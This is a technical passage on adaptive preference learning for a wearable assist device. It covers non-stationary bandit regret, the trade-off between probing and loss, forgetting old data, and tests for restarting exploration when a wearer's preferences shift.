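All these stopping rules assume that the wearer's preferences stay the same. Suppose the best setting moves by 1 after pair 50 in the schedule with a gap of 1. By then both halves of each pair are identical, so the wearer's answers are still a coin toss and the agent can't detect the change. Each later pair loses 2 more units, for a total of 100, which is four times the planned loss for the entire schedule. With a fading gap, the agent would still receive some evidence of the change, but it would weaken over time while the weight of old answers grew.

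Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that this problem is general in bandits. A method whose regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes must have regret at least of order $T/\log T$ over $T$ rounds when the options can change abruptly. For a million rounds, that is about 72,000, ignoring constants. Methods that discount or discard old data can come close to $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate in that setting, which gives 1,000 for the same million rounds.

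The agent therefore has to give up some reward to probing even when nothing changes. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, calculates the trade-off for a simple case without noise. One option is best at first, but one of $m$ rivals may improve at an unknown time. Suppose that each probe loses $g$ in reward, as does each round in which the agent overlooks the improvement. If the agent tries a random rival with probability $p$ in each round, it loses an average of $gpT$ over $T$ rounds without changes. After an improvement, it takes an average of $m/p$ rounds to find the better option, losing $gm/p$ in the meantime.

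With one rival, $g = 0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, the best probability is 1%, which makes both losses about 50. Probing a tenth as often would lower the first loss to 5 but raise the second to 500. Zhang proves that no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor in this family of problems. A wearer's answers are noisy, so an agent would usually need several comparisons to recognise an improvement that Zhang's agent sees at once.

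### Limiting memory

Keskin and Zeevi found a way to escape wrong estimates without deliberate probing. The agent holds its control $x$ fixed for a block of rounds, estimates the unknown parameter from that block alone, and then chooses the next control. If $\tau$ rounds have already passed, the next block has to last for $w$ rounds, where

$$w\ge\frac{\nu\log(\tau+w)}{x^2}$$

and $\nu$ is a constant that the designer chooses. When the control is half as strong, the block has to be about four times as long. The agent therefore collects enough information for each new estimate even when its control is weak.

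In Keskin and Zeevi's earlier example, 20% of runs had settled on a wrong estimate. With limited memory, more than 95% of runs came within 5% of the true value. They also prove that the estimates track a slowly changing parameter, but only if the parameter moves steadily away from the value at which learning stops.

This remedy doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. A weak control still gives a little information, which accumulates over a long block, whereas comparing two identical gaits gives none. Forgetting old answers would only make the agent less certain. That could still help if the agent uses a rule like the one above, because its growing variance would eventually make it probe again.

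How much to forget is a separate problem. *DARLING* (2026) describes a trade-off in which forgetting too much makes estimates noisy and forgetting too little leaves them biased towards the past. Uniform forgetting also discards knowledge that is still correct. For example, a wearer who has grown stronger may want a firmer push at the same point in the stride. The agent should then relearn how hard to push but keep its estimate of the timing.

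*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) restores uncertainty only where predictions go wrong. When a prediction misses by more than the recent average error for that user, the method increases the variance in the direction of the features involved, in proportion to the squared error. It never makes the agent less certain than it was before it had any data.

They tested the method on 1,500 people's ratings of replies from 21 language models, and simulated changes in preference by reversing some of the ratings. With moderate changes, it scored 4.0 points higher than greedy selection and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything equally. With stable preferences, it did about as well as greedy selection. However, these people gave scores, which show the size of an error, whereas from a comparison the agent learns only that it predicted the wrong winner.

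### When to restart probing

Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, treat the objective as constant until a measurement falls outside the range that their model allows. The algorithm then deletes its data and starts again. It needs no estimate of how fast the objective changes, but it can detect a change only at the setting it is trying. Slow drift is also hard to detect, because small changes can look like noise for a few steps until together they are large enough to justify a restart (*DAL*, 2025).

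A single comparison is too crude for such a test, since even a prediction made with 95% confidence fails one time in twenty. In the worked example, the agent could instead occasionally have the wearer compare ten pairs of settings, each with a gap of 1 and centred on its best guess. If the guess is still right, the wearer should choose the higher setting about half the time. If the optimum has moved by 1, the wearer will choose the setting on that side 88% of the time.

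If the agent restarts probing when at least eight of the ten answers favour the same side, it would detect the shift 89% of the time and raise a false alarm 11% of the time. Each check adds 5 units of loss, and an undetected shift adds 2 units per pair. If shifts happen once in 500 pairs on average, checking about every 50 pairs balances the two losses, ignoring missed shifts and false alarms.

The designer can also schedule a check after an event likely to change preferences, such as an injury, a new strap or several weeks of practice. If the wearer's body may have changed, old readings that a gait was safe may no longer hold. The agent should then return to a gait known to be safe now and rebuild the safe set from there, while keeping earlier reports of danger.

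### Warning signs

A run of nearly identical pairs in the records is one sign that a schedule's trials have stopped adding information about preferences. This is normal after probing has ended as planned, but if it happens earlier, the rule for choosing pairs may be selecting comparisons that are hard to answer, as volume removal can. Setting a minimum gap within each pair or choosing pairs by information gain should help.

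A safe set that stops growing is harder to interpret, because the agent may have reached the true limit or may be too cautious. The designer can work out whether perfectly accurate readings at the edge of the set would justify adding another setting. If so, repeating trials there will help; otherwise, the missing information has to come from outside the trials.

The agent may also stay confident without trying anything new. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found that after preferences changed, errors on qualities the model had learned well, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, were largest for the users who cared most about them, and persisted as training continued. The designer should therefore check whether the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is still growing, and whether recent trials have varied enough to support the agent's confidence.

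Another useful test is to compare the agent's predictions with the wearer's answers. If the agent predicts the winner with 88% confidence in each of 20 pairs, it should be right about 18 times. If that confidence is justified, it would be right 12 times or fewer in only about one in 700 such sets, so a score that low probably means that the wearer's preferences have changed or the model was wrong from the start.
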